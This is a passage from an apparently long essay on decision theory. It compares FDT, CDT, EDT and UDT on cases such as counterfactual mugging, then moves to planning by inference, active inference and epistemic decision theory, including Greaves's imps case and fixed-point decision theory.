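Without such a defence, no theory can do at least as well as every other in every fair problem. One theory could still have the best average, but that depends on how the problems are weighted. *FDT in an Evolutionary Environment* sets FDT in direct competition with other theories, and the result of any such contest depends on how often each kind of situation comes up. One-boxers do well where Newcomb predictors are common. Where the two boxes set up for FDT are common, CDT agents collect twice as much as FDT agents.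 Someone who builds agents for a known environment can weight problems by how often they occur there. Everyone else has to use their own probabilities about the future, and the score doesn't show whether those are reasonable.

Anyone scoring decision theories must also decide whether to count problems that the agent's own theory makes impossible. In the smoking case, smoking is a sign of the gene. But if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, with or without the gene, and smoking would no longer be a sign of it. An agent who knows that she follows CDT therefore can't consistently apply the cancer statistics to herself. Nor can an agent who knows that she follows EDT, since people like her all abstain. It seems harsh to mark a theory down for acting on false information, but leaving such problems out removes a standard objection to EDT.

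### What to score, and from which moment

In a case called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Suppose his predictions are always right. The coin has landed tails, and he asks for the money.

Before the toss, if the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If he instead judges payers and refusers correctly with probability r, paying is worth $5,000r − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%. Once the agent has seen tails, paying costs her $100. People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about which of them should count as the score.

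Scoring policies instead of acts does not by itself favour paying. After tails, the agent gives heads a probability of zero, so even the policy of paying has an expected value of −$100. Paying has the higher expected value only if we also calculate from an earlier moment, and for a causal theorist it matters how early. Suppose the predictor has already judged the agent but has not yet tossed the coin. On a causal reading, a policy of paying cannot change his judgement, so it only adds a 50% chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50. On an evidential or functional reading, the policy goes together with a favourable judgement and is still worth $4,950. A causal agent would want to commit herself to paying only if she could do so before the predictor judged her.

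This case helped change the theory that Yudkowsky defends. In 2010 he proposed timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent treats its choice as the output of its decision procedure, as in FDT, but first takes into account everything it has observed. After tails, a TDT agent gives no weight to the $10,000 and refuses to pay. According to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, FDT and updateless decision theory (UDT) superseded TDT because TDT fails in cases like this one. A UDT agent pays because it picks the policy that was best according to its probabilities before it observed anything. But refusing is a failure only if we score agents from before the toss. If we score them after tails, the TDT agent is right to refuse, and agents that follow FDT or UDT lose $100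 for nothing.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, defends the later standpoint. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he argues that an agent should try to do as well as she can in her present situation and treat her future acts like someone else's, since she directly controls only her present act. He applies this to a case in which the agent first faces Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the prediction was accurate. If she thinks the predictor expected one-boxing, then under CDT she should take one box and bet that the prediction was right. She knows in advance that she would do better to take both boxes and bet that it was wrong. This looks bad when the whole sequence is scored, but Schwarz doesn't think it discredits the standard for single choices.

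Schwarz's support for committing to one box in advance fits this standard. He describes someone who binds herself to one-boxing as turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, with no decision left to make. He also points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that decision theorists commonly accept that it is sometimes better to be irrational. On that view, we cannot tell from a success-first score whether a theory's advice is right.

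Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "decision problem". One is a decision point, which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires at a given moment and the acts then available. The other is the whole arrangement the agent is placed in, which we can model as a function from decision procedures to outcomes. The outcome may depend on what the procedure would choose at several decision points, including some that never occur, but not on how the procedure works internally. In counterfactual mugging, the decision point contains only the tails case and a request for $100. The arrangement also includes the heads case, where the predictor's payment depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

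Someone who wants advice needs to know what to do at a decision point, while someone who designs an agent needs to know how a procedure will fare across the whole scenario. This suggests that CDT and EDT evaluate acts, UDT evaluates policies, and the two kinds of evaluation don't contradict each other. The main objection is that an agent's choices normally serve a common purpose. An agent who wants, before the coin toss, to be someone who pays, but refuses to pay after tails, is working against herself. If her future acts are like another person's, as Schwarz holds, this conflict is much less troubling. Whether the two kinds of evaluation are compatible therefore depends partly on how unified an agent has to be over time.

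We can also remove the conflict by excluding any arrangement in which the predictor consults an imagined agent who is sure that she really sees tails. The imagined agent must then allow that she may be imaginary, and the real agent must allow the same, because she can't tell the difference. If she gives each possibility a 50% chance, paying has a 50% chance of causing the real agent to receive $10,000 and a 50% chance of costing $100, so it is worth $4,950 even to a causal agent who has seen tails. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem with a conscious simulation works in much the same way. The exclusion removes one of the main cases for preferring UDT, even though it looks like a modest requirement that agents have accurate beliefs.

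### Metrics and the theories they favour

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld doubts that there is a neutral metric for scoring decision theories. He says there is no agreed way to tell which theory does better even on a single problem. He thinks choosing a metric is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, and that it is fairly easy to match each plausible metric with a plausible theory.

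| What the metric measures | Newcomb's problem | Smoking case | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the act causes, given what the agent now knows | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse | CDT |
| How people who perform the act do on average, given what the agent now knows | One box | Abstain | Refuse | EDT |
| What follows if the agent's procedure outputs the act, given what the agent now knows | One box | Smoke | Refuse | TDT |
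| What follows if the agent's procedure outputs the policy, given what the agent knew at the start | One box | Smoke | Pay | FDT |

Each metric is a recognisable version of "the most utility", and the theory that maximises a given metric scores best on it. Anyone who calls counterfactual mugging a success for FDT is already using the metric in the last row.

One critic of FDT makes a similar point with an invented "genetic decision theory", in which people with the same genes count as a single agent. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, its followers cooperate because they assume that both twins will choose alike. The theory does very well by its own assumptions, but that is no reason to think that agents are collections of genes. Defenders of FDT can reply that this assumption is false and that followers can lose by acting on it. Identical twins sometimes choose differently,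 and a follower who cooperates with a twin who defects gets nothing. FDT's assumption that exact copies choose alike is true. This is a good reply, but it relies on the accuracy of FDT's model, not on a neutral comparison of payoffs.

Oesterheld conjectures that a neutral metric is hard to find, which leaves room for progress by other means. We may be more confident about what to do in a particular case than about any metric. In the kidnapping case, John pays for an extra red light if he follows EDT. Few people would do that, and it is reasonable to count it against EDT. But this objection relies on a judgement about what John should do, and someone who scores decision theories by torture per red light need not share it.

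### Whether there is a fact to find

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) extend the problem from decisions to beliefs. They argue that we can't choose norms of rationality by picking the ones that win, because a precise definition of "winning" either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or replaces what we ultimately care about with another objective.

One rule is that you should never follow a plan if you are certain that another would leave you better off. Standard arguments show that people who obey it behave as if they maximised expected utility with some set of probabilities, but the rule doesn't determine which probabilities. One person could think rain 10% likely and another 90% likely, and both could obey the rule while betting against each other.

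A record of past success provides more guidance, but only if whatever produced the success is still operating. We need some reason to believe that it is, and if that reason is always another record of success, the justification never ends. Guarantees of good long-run performance help only agents who can recover from their mistakes. Clifton and DiGiovanni also reject judging a rule by whether its recommendations seem right. They say that if we care about consequences, an appealing recommendation is not in itself a sign of a good rule. They conclude that we also need principles accepted for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses.

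Some readers objected that nobody thinks avoiding certain losses is enough to settle what to do. The objection is fair, but the essay also covers other meanings of winning. Another reader defended talk of winning in Newcomb's problem because it draws attention to which outcomes can really occur. With a reliable predictor, almost nobody takes both boxes and finds the million. Two-boxers agree, but they deny that an agent should therefore ignore that possibility when she compares her options. The defence therefore depends on a principle about which possibilities to consider. This supports Clifton and DiGiovanni's conclusion, although it doesn't show that every such principle is equally good.

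The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a fact about which theory is better. It says arguing over decision theories is more like arguing over the best programming language than over the structure of benzene. The post lists eight things that "better" could mean. One is how well the agent would do if a miracle overrode its programming at the moment of choice. By that standard, CDT wins in Newcomb's problem, because the miracle would not change the prediction. If we instead compare the agents who actually take each option, EDT wins. We could also suppose that the miracle happened when someone first programmed the agent, or ask how programmers who favour each theory fare. According to the post, nothing remains to debate once we specify the question.

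The post supports this with a joke theory, Floating Decision Theory, which tells people who fall off a skyscraper to float to the ground. Floating would be the better outcome, but nobody can choose it. If a perfect predictor has foreseen an agent's choice, she is also physically unable to choose anything else, so our ordinary sense of what makes one choice better than another may not apply to her. A commenter replied that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent is given, and that if floating were one of them, she should take it. This reply resolves the skyscraper case but not Newcomb's problem, where people disagree about what would have happened if the agent had taken the other option.

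Another commenter compared decision theory to chemistry. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists once thought about materials in different ways, each useful for its own purposes, and it might have seemed that none was best. Modern chemistry then proved far more accurate and useful than any of them. Decision theory has already gained probability theory and the theory of utility, and similar discoveries may follow. A third commenter answered that the comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents or make good predictions, whereas most people who argue about decision theory seem to want to know what is rational. The comparison shows that present disagreement is weak evidence against a best theory, but it doesn't provide a way to test for one, as experiments did for chemistry.

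The post admits that its argument is not a proof. "Better" has eight possible meanings, but they may not all be equally important to someone who has to choose. Schwarz could say that the person choosing needs to know only what she should do now, given her options. An anti-realist will answer that this selects one question without showing that the others are mistaken. Both can accept every calculation in the table of metrics, so no further result about payoffs will change either one's mind.

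Another commenter objected that the discussion takes the notion of an outcome for granted. Suppose he buys a luxury sedan for $10,000, pays $5 to swap it for a motorcycle and another $5 to swap that for a sports car, and sells the sports car for $9,995. He has lost $15 and has no vehicle, which looks like a standard case of certain loss, but he has had the use of three vehicles and may think that well worth $15. He added that agents can have preferences about how they decide, such as how risky or complicated the method is. If they do, two theories that bring an agent the same money can give it different amounts of utility.

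## Putting the goal into the world model

The theories discussed so far keep values and beliefs apart. Predictive processing suggests a design with no separate utility function, in which the agent expects to get what it wants and acts to make that expectation true.

Wentworth built his 2020 question around this idea. When someone sees that her shoelace is untied, she updates her model to match the world. When she is hungry, she strongly expects to eat soon, and she makes the world fit that expectation by looking for food. Both responses reduce her prediction error. On this view, success is a match between model and world, and nothing in the model marks food as valuable.

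She could also remove the error by no longer expecting to eat, which would take much less effort. *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical paper, explains why this doesn't happen. The brain weights each error by its precision, an estimate of how reliable the error signal is. While a person is acting, the brain gives very little weight to the signal that the expected result hasn't happened yet, so the prediction survives until the action makes it true. An expectation can therefore work as a goal only if evidence against it counts for little, which would be a fault in an ordinary belief. Wentworth asked how many such expectations we could build into a model without breaking it.

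### Planning by inference

Planning by inference turns the idea into a calculation. The agent works out how probable each action is if it succeeds, and picks an action at random with those probabilities. By Bayes's rule,

P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

P(a) is the action's prior probability, or how likely the agent was to do a before assuming success. P(success) is the same for every action, so an action's probability given success is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of success.

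Abram Demski, who described planning by inference in Wentworth's discussion, gave an example in which the prior makes the agent choose badly. An agent has $25 and needs $200 for rent. It can gamble its money, with a 1 in 16 chance of making the $200. It also knows tomorrow's winning lottery numbers, and entering them is certain to work. But the prior for entering those numbers is one in a million, the chance that an agent acting at random would do so. Demski gave no prior for the gamble, but if it is 1 in 10, the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × 1/16 = 0.00625, and the lottery numbers have a weight of 0.000001. If the agent assumes it will succeed and infers its action from that, it favours the gamble by 6,250 to 1, although it knows a sure way to pay the rent.

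The agent can repeat the calculation, using each result as the prior for the next round.

| Rounds | Weight of the gamble | Weight of the lottery numbers | Odds |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 100,000 to 1 for the gamble |
| 1 | 0.00625 | 0.000001 | 6,250 to 1 for the gamble |
| 2 | 0.00039 | 0.000001 | 391 to 1 for the gamble |
| 3 | 0.000024 | 0.000001 | 24 to 1 for the gamble |
| 4 | 0.0000015 | 0.000001 | 1.5 to 1 for the gamble |
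| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 10 to 1 for the lottery numbers |

After k rounds, an action's weight is P(a) × P(success | a)^k. This is the weight it would have if the agent had supposed that the action would work k times in a row, so unreliable actions lose weight relative to reliable ones with every round. We can also write the weight as P(a) × exp(ln P(success | a) / T), where T = 1/k. T acts like a temperature in physics, and it falls from 1 after one round to 0.2 after five. At a high temperature, the agent chooses randomly with probabilities close to its prior, and at a low temperature it nearly always takes the action most likely to succeed.

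Demski suggested that the temperature could represent how long an agent has thought. A random search begins with the actions that come to mind most easily and finds better ones as it continues. He considered this a fairly nice account of limited reasoning, but pointed out that people and AI systems don't generally search this way and that many improvements to the search would break the formula.

Another participant objected that an agent who knows the winning numbers should expect to win. Demski replied that the agent must still enter them, one number at a time. Knowing the numbers guarantees success once the agent enters them, but doesn't make the agent likely to enter them. If entering the right numbers were a single action with the same 1 in 10 prior as the gamble, one round would favour it over the gamble by 16 to 1. The result therefore depends on how we divide behaviour into actions,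 which seems irrelevant to how the agent should pay its rent.

Burr (2017), in *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*, discusses a related gap. Expecting to have lunch doesn't determine the steps that lead to lunch, and some ways of getting it are much worse than others. Burr thinks the body and its surroundings narrow the choice. In an experiment he describes, monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach before they learned which was correct. Until then, activity in a brain area that prepares movements represented both reaches. Afterwards, activity for the correct reach grew stronger and activity for the other died down. If brains generally prepare a few feasible actions in parallel, that could explain where a prior over actions comes from, though the best action may not be among them.

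We can remove the bias towards familiar actions by giving every action the same prior. *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (2013) proves that the action most probable given success then has the highest expected utility, if we scale utilities from 0 to 1 and treat them as chances of success. The agent also has to take that action, instead of picking at random according to each action's probability given success. With equal priors for the two ways of paying the rent, an agent that picks at random in this way still gambles 1 time in 17.

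Planning by inference can also make an agent too optimistic about luck, as *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) explains. These models usually turn rewards into probabilities by weighting each outcome in proportion to e raised to the power of its reward. Suppose one action always brings a reward of 1, while another brings 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 1, but the sure action gets a weight of e, or 2.72, and the risky one gets the average of 1 and e², or 4.19. With equal priors, an agent that supposes it will succeed favours the risky action by about 3 to 2, because it supposes that it will be lucky as well as choose well. To correct this, Nuijten and colleagues use an extra term, published by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues in 2024, that penalises randomness in the policy. They show that the corrected calculation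 is equivalent to maximising expected reward.

### When the agent predicts itself correctly

In the rent example, the agent's prior gives it almost no chance of entering the lottery numbers. After five rounds it will probably enter them, so the prior predicted its behavior poorly. Garrabrant's *What would I do?* presents an algorithm that avoids this mismatch by predicting what it will output if it wins and copying that distribution.

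Such an algorithm needs probabilities for its own output. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but an agent may have to act before it can work that fact out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a logical inductor, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The statements include claims about the results of long computations and about the inductor's own probabilities.

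Let q(a) be the agent's own predicted probability that it will do a. When it copies the prediction conditional on winning, it does a with probability q(a) × P(win | a) / P(win). If the prediction is accurate, this must equal q(a), so P(win | a) must equal P(win) for every action the agent might take. The agent can't remain undecided between the gamble and the lottery numbers, because one wins 1 time in 16 and the other always wins. A prediction that meets this condition is a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct once the agent has acted on it. Such self-fulfilling predictions can also cause trouble. Demski compared the requirement to supposing success infinitely many times, which lowers the temperature to zero. Garrabrant concluded that the algorithm ends up doing the same as one that maximises expected utility.

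The equation alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent that is certain it will gamble is also at a fixed point, because supposing success can't raise a probability of zero. If it gives the lottery numbers any chance, each round multiplies their odds by 16. The result therefore assumes that every action keeps a nonzero probability, perhaps because the agent occasionally acts at random. It also assumes that the agent has accurate beliefs about its own output and about how well each action would do. A logical inductor's beliefs become accurate only over a long series of similar questions. Beliefs about how untaken actions would have done are especially hard to check, because the agent can't observe those actions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this unobservability as one of the two obstacles.

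P(win | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, so this algorithm is a form of EDT. According to Demski, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is right only 99.9% of the time, and the agent knows more about its own move than the predictor does, it takes both boxes. The agent can already foresee its choice, so choosing gives it no new evidence about the opaque box. It cooperates with a twin only if the random elements in their decisions match or are closely enough correlated, and it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Requiring the agent to predict itself correctly fixes the rent example but doesn't settle the older disputes about winning.

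### Active inference

Active inference is predictive processing's theory of action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed much of it. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, describe choice as reducing the difference between the states an agent desires and the states it can reach. In the version that Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) review in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, the agent gives each action a score, its expected free energy, and prefers actions with low scores:

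G(a) = −E[ln p\*(o)] − I(s; o | a)

Here o is a future observation and s is the hidden state of the world that produces it. E is an average over the observations the agent predicts if it takes action a. The preference distribution p\* gives high probability to observations the agent wants, and ln p\*(o) is the utility of o. The first term is therefore expected utility with its sign reversed. I(s; o | a) is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the observation. An action can have a lower score because the agent expects it to lead to preferred observations or to provide information about the hidden state.

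The same score equals risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the distribution of observations the agent predicts and the one it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations are even when the state is known.

Minimizing expected free energy can recommend an action with lower expected utility. Suppose an agent's preference distribution gives 75% to outcome A and 25% to outcome B. One action always produces A. Another produces A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and its outcome fully reveals the hidden state. The sure action has an expected utility of ln 0.75 = −0.29, and the uncertain one has −0.56. But the uncertain action also provides 0.56 nats of information, so its expected free energy is 0, lower than the sure action's 0.29. The agent therefore prefers the uncertain action even if it can never use the information. In ordinary decision theory, information is worth having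 only if the agent values knowledge for its own sake or can use it to make better choices later.

So active inference has a different success condition, in which getting the less preferred outcome a quarter of the time can be ideal. The scale of the utilities also matters. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, but it would make an active inference agent give less weight to information.

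The probability of choosing an action is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−γG(a)). The prior π₀ represents the agent's habits, and γ is an inverse temperature, like k in the rent example. If γ is low, a strong habit can outweigh a much better action.

An agent doesn't seek information merely because it assumes it will succeed. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) attributes information seeking to an additional entropy term in the objective. Nuijten and colleagues show that the full theory needs both this kind of term and the separate correction for planning. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both did better than agents that lacked either. The experiments support combining the two corrections, but they don't show that an agent should value information it can't use.

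### Evidential or causal

Putting the goal into the world model doesn't determine which hypothetical cases count. Planning by inference, as Demski describes it, uses P(success | a), like EDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time and the two choices have equal priors, conditioning on success makes one-boxing 90 times as probable as two-boxing. A causal version would use P(success | do(a)) instead and slightly favour two-boxing.

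Sweeney and colleagues compare active inference with six frameworks, including Bayesian decision theory and reinforcement learning, but not with EDT or CDT. They do call the actions an agent considers while planning "counterfactual interventions", and their formula for prediction has a causal form. To predict the next state, the agent starts with its beliefs about the current state, which are the same whichever action it considers, and works out what each action would do to that state. In Newcomb's problem, the current state includes the contents of the opaque box, so an agent that applies the formula in the standard way gives the box the same chance of being full whether it takes one box or two. Both choices reveal the contents, so the information term is also the same, and an agent that prefers more money takes both boxes.

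*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) explicitly uses Pearl's do-operator to derive the active inference objective. The operator alone does not commit an agent to two-boxing, because FDT uses it too. Whether the agent two-boxes depends on whether its model connects its choice to the prediction. Active inference provides no reason of its own to include or omit that connection.

### Dark rooms and lions

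Critics have long objected that an agent that acts only to reduce surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there. Surprise here means how improbable an observation is under the agent's model. *The Problems with Prediction* sets out the argument. If all action reduces surprise, the ideal agent looks for a place without unexpected stimuli, and the safest such place has no stimuli at all. A creature that lived there would starve without reproducing. Animals don't generally behave like this, so something other than reducing surprise must drive their actions.

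Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the model predicts. A person whose model predicts regular meals and company would be very surprised to find herself alone and hungry in the dark. She would be least surprised in the kind of environment to which her species has adapted. Active inference also gives her a reason to leave, because she learns nothing by staying in a room she knows is empty.

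This answers the literal objection, but it lets theorists explain any behaviour by attributing whatever expectations fit it, so the theory predicts very little. The reply also blurs the difference between what an agent thinks probable and what it values. An amateur runner may badly want to win a marathon that she is almost sure she will lose. If wanting to win is just expecting to win, she has to give winning both a high and a low probability.

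*Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2020) raises the same problem for events that are improbable but dangerous. Someone is walking through tall grass in the savannah on a windy day when the grass rustles. The cause is probably the wind, but it could be a lion. According to predictive processing, people attend to the signals they expect to be most reliable. On a windy day a rustle is poor evidence of a lion, so the walker should give it little attention, which could get her killed.

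Ransom and colleagues suggest adding expected utility. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a lion, being caught has a utility of −1,000, and looking lowers utility by 1 but always lets the walker escape. Looking then has an expected utility of −1 and ignoring the rustle has −10, so looking is worthwhile even though a lion is unlikely.

Ransom and colleagues also consider replies that stay within predictive processing. Miller and Clark proposed in 2018 that brain circuits below the cortex adjust precision to reflect the state of the body and what is valuable to the organism. Ransom and colleagues answer that these circuits may well influence attention, but this doesn't show that they do so by changing estimates of reliability. If pressing a button brought a $1,000 reward only 1% of the time, the link between button and reward would have low precision, yet people would probably concentrate hard.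 Ransom and colleagues also deny that the problem is solved by Anil Seth's proposal that emotions are predictions about the body's internal state. They conclude that reducing prediction error can't explain everything the mind does.

If we treat looking as an action, the formula for expected free energy suggests a better reply, because it uses one distribution for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers. The walker can predict a 1% chance of being caught if she ignores the rustle, while her preference distribution makes being caught e^1,000 times less probable than walking on safely. The first term of the formula then favours looking by the same margin as before. The runner can likewise expect to lose and prefer to win. But Sweeney and colleagues describe the preference distribution as fixed and separate from the agent's model of its surroundings, so nothing the walker observes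 about lions will revise it. It is a utility function in logarithmic form, so an agent that handles the lion correctly still has a goal separate from that model.

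## Accurate beliefs when the world reacts to them

Under Wentworth's first candidate for success, an agent succeeds if it has an accurate model and makes the choices that maximise utility as calculated in that model. Accuracy is a simple idea for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect the rain, but it is less simple for people whose beliefs help determine whether those beliefs are true.

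The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes several such people in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who favours people with little confidence. If her credence that she will get it is x, her chance is 1 − x.

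We can understand accuracy in two ways here. If it is a quantity to maximise, Bob should be certain either that he will make it or that he will fall. Either belief will turn out to be exactly right, whereas a credence of 0.7 will be some way from the truth whatever happens. If accuracy is a condition that any acceptable belief must meet, Bob may have any credence, because each one matches the chance it produces.

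### Accuracy as a quantity to maximise

Philosophers who treat accuracy as the basic goal of belief often measure it with the quadratic score, or Brier score. For each proposition, we square the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). A credence of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the proposition is true and 0.49 if it is false. We then add up the scores, and a lower total means greater accuracy.

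The score normally discourages exaggeration. If an event has a fixed chance of 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a credence of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3. But Bob's chance of success equals his credence x, so his expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is also 0.21 at 0.7 but falls to zero at 0 and 1. The score therefore gives him no reason to prefer certainty of success to certainty of a fall.

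Greaves's most troublesome case is called Imps. Emily is walking in a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse and may come out to play. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2.

If Emily believes what she sees, each summerhouse child has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 1/2 in each, which costs 0.25 per child and 2.5 in total. If she can make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. She is then completely wrong about one proposition and completely right about ten, for a total of 1. For credences in between, her expected inaccuracy is

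(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

which falls all the way from x = 1 to x = 0. With this score, the false belief pays whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Other scores can give a different result for ten children, but for any measure of accuracy we can construct a similar case in which the false belief does best.

Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, and she thinks that rational belief, as we ordinarily understand it, doesn't allow Emily to take it. But taking it maximizes expected accuracy, whether we calculate that as in EDT or as in CDT, because Emily's credence is both evidence about what the children will do and a cause of it.

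The two versions disagree in another of her cases, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague embezzled money. The colleague has already predicted how confident she would be of his guilt. With a probability equal to that predicted confidence, he then tampered with some files, making each statement in them as likely to be false as true. Suppose that there are ten statements and his prediction is perfect. On the evidential version, being certain of his guilt is a sign that he tampered with the files, and the totals are again 2.5 for the truth and 1 for the falsehood, so Charlie should believe that he is innocent. On the causal version, doubting his guilt can't change the files and gains her nothing, so she keeps her true belief. A causal theorist can therefore avoid recommending the false belief in this case but still has to deal with Imps.

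### Refusing the bribe

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, argue that Greaves left most of Emily's beliefs out of the total. Someone with credences in eleven propositions must also have credences in their combinations. One such combination is that the child in front of her is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes the truth, this combination has a 1/2 chance of being true, and her credence in it is 1/2. If she takes the bribe, it is certain to be true, but her credence in it is 0.

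Joyce and Weatherson therefore average the Brier score over every proposition that can be built from the original eleven. Believing the truth then has an average inaccuracy of about 0.25, while taking the bribe has 0.5, the worst possible average for coherent credences. They show that believing the truth also does better than taking the bribe on many other scores.

Their reason for counting everything also applies in cases without mind-reading children. Suppose one forecaster predicts no rain all week. Another predicts one storm, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. It comes on Thursday. If we score only the daily forecasts, the first forecaster has a total squared error of 1 and the second has a worse total of 1.125, even though only the second predicted a storm.

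As Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge, their result covers only bribes that require certainty in one fully specific falsehood. They suspect that people can often gain accuracy by departing from their evidence in other ways, and in fact Emily can. If her credence in the child in front of her is x, her expected average over all the propositions is

¼ × [1 + s(2x² − 4x + 1)], where s = [(1 − x/2)² + (x/2)²]¹⁰

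This is 0.2498 at x = 1, 0.5 at x = 0, and 0.2485 at x = 0.4, so Emily still does slightly better with a credence of 0.4 in what she can plainly see than with full belief. Counting every proposition removes the incentive to deny it completely, but not the incentive to doubt it.

A stricter reply would forbid trade-offs altogether. Selim Berker holds that when we assess a belief in one proposition, it is irrelevant whether the belief leads to true beliefs in others. This rules out every version of the bribe, but it also rules out much else, including a seemingly good argument for having credences that add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in rain next week and 0.4 in no rain. His average inaccuracy is 0.26 whatever happens, and he could lower it to 0.25 by changing both credences to 0.5. But the change makes one of the credences less accurate, so someone who bans all trade-offs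 can't use this argument. Supporters of a ban sometimes compare the separateness of propositions with the separateness of persons in ethics, where it seems wrong to harm one person to benefit others. Sharadin, in *Epistemic Consequentialism*, argues that the comparison doesn't support a ban.

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, keep accuracy as the goal and allow trade-offs, but they separate the act of adopting a belief from the state of having it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man buys groceries from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Suppose the list says butter and he buys margarine. His mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter", her mistake is in the record. Acts are good if they change the world in the right way, whereas beliefs are good if they fit the world as it is.

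If Emily cares only about accuracy, her best act is to adopt the false belief that there is no child in front of her. But whichever credence she adopts, she has conclusive evidence that the child is there, so by her own best estimate the most accurate belief state includes the belief that the child is there. Konek and Levinstein think epistemic rationality concerns belief states rather than acts, so on their view Emily is irrational if she adopts the false belief, even though doing so makes her beliefs more accurate overall.

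This reply depends on the delicate assumption that, after Emily has talked herself into a credence of 0, her best estimate is still based on the known chance of 1 rather than on her credence. Konek and Levinstein regard such cases as pathological and accept that their rule for handling them isn't fully general. The rule would give the wrong answer if somebody bribed Emily to have false beliefs about the chances themselves.

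### Accuracy as a constraint

On the state-based view, a belief is acceptable only if the person who holds it would not consider another belief more accurate. In Greaves's cases, the beliefs that meet this condition are the ones that match the chances they produce. They are fixed points, like the self-predictions that remain correct after an agent acts on them.

| Case | Chance when the credence is x | Credence with the lowest expected inaccuracy | Fixed points |
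|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's leap | x | 0 or 1 | Every credence |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − x | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Emily and the child in front of her | 1, whatever x is | 0 | 1 |

If we require a fixed point, Emily can't take either the full bribe or the milder one, because the child is there whatever she believes.

The requirement can also lower an agent's utility. If Alice could choose her credence and cared only about the promotion, she would choose 0, which would guarantee it. The only credence that meets the requirement is 1/2, which gives her an even chance. Someone who thinks that winning just means getting the most utility has to say that Alice wins with a completely wrong belief, whereas on Wentworth's first candidate she would not have succeeded.

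The constraint leaves Bob free to believe anything, so he needs some other way to choose. Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) provides one. Scott Garrabrant named the theory and contributed many of its ideas, and Abram Demski sets it out in Demski's essay *FixDT*. An agent that follows FixDT doesn't start with a probability distribution. It starts with a map f from distributions to distributions, where f(p) describes what will happen if the agent believes p. For an agent that thinks its beliefs have no influence, f gives the same result for every p, and that result is an ordinary prior. The agent then settles on a distribution that meets two constraints:

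- **Epistemic constraint:** f(p) = p, so the belief does not refute itself.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the distributions that pass the first test, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

Bob wants to reach the other side, so he believes that he will. He doesn't have to weigh accuracy against utility, because he uses utility only to choose among beliefs that are already accurate according to f. If he had to maximise accuracy as well as utility, he would need a rate for trading them off, which Wentworth's condition doesn't provide.

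FixDT also doesn't need a separate notion of action. Demski imagines wiring a robot's motor directly to the robot's credence that the motor will turn on, so that when the robot settles on a belief about the motor, it also settles what the motor will do. The robot's limbs are then just parts of the world that react to its beliefs. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, similarly says that an agent sees something as under its control if the probabilities it assigns to the possibilities track how desirable it finds them.

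In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, an agent can choose a fixed point at which both probably cooperate, if it thinks its twin's probability of cooperating is tied to its own. Demski considers this little better than what EDT already offers.

### Why the map has to be continuous

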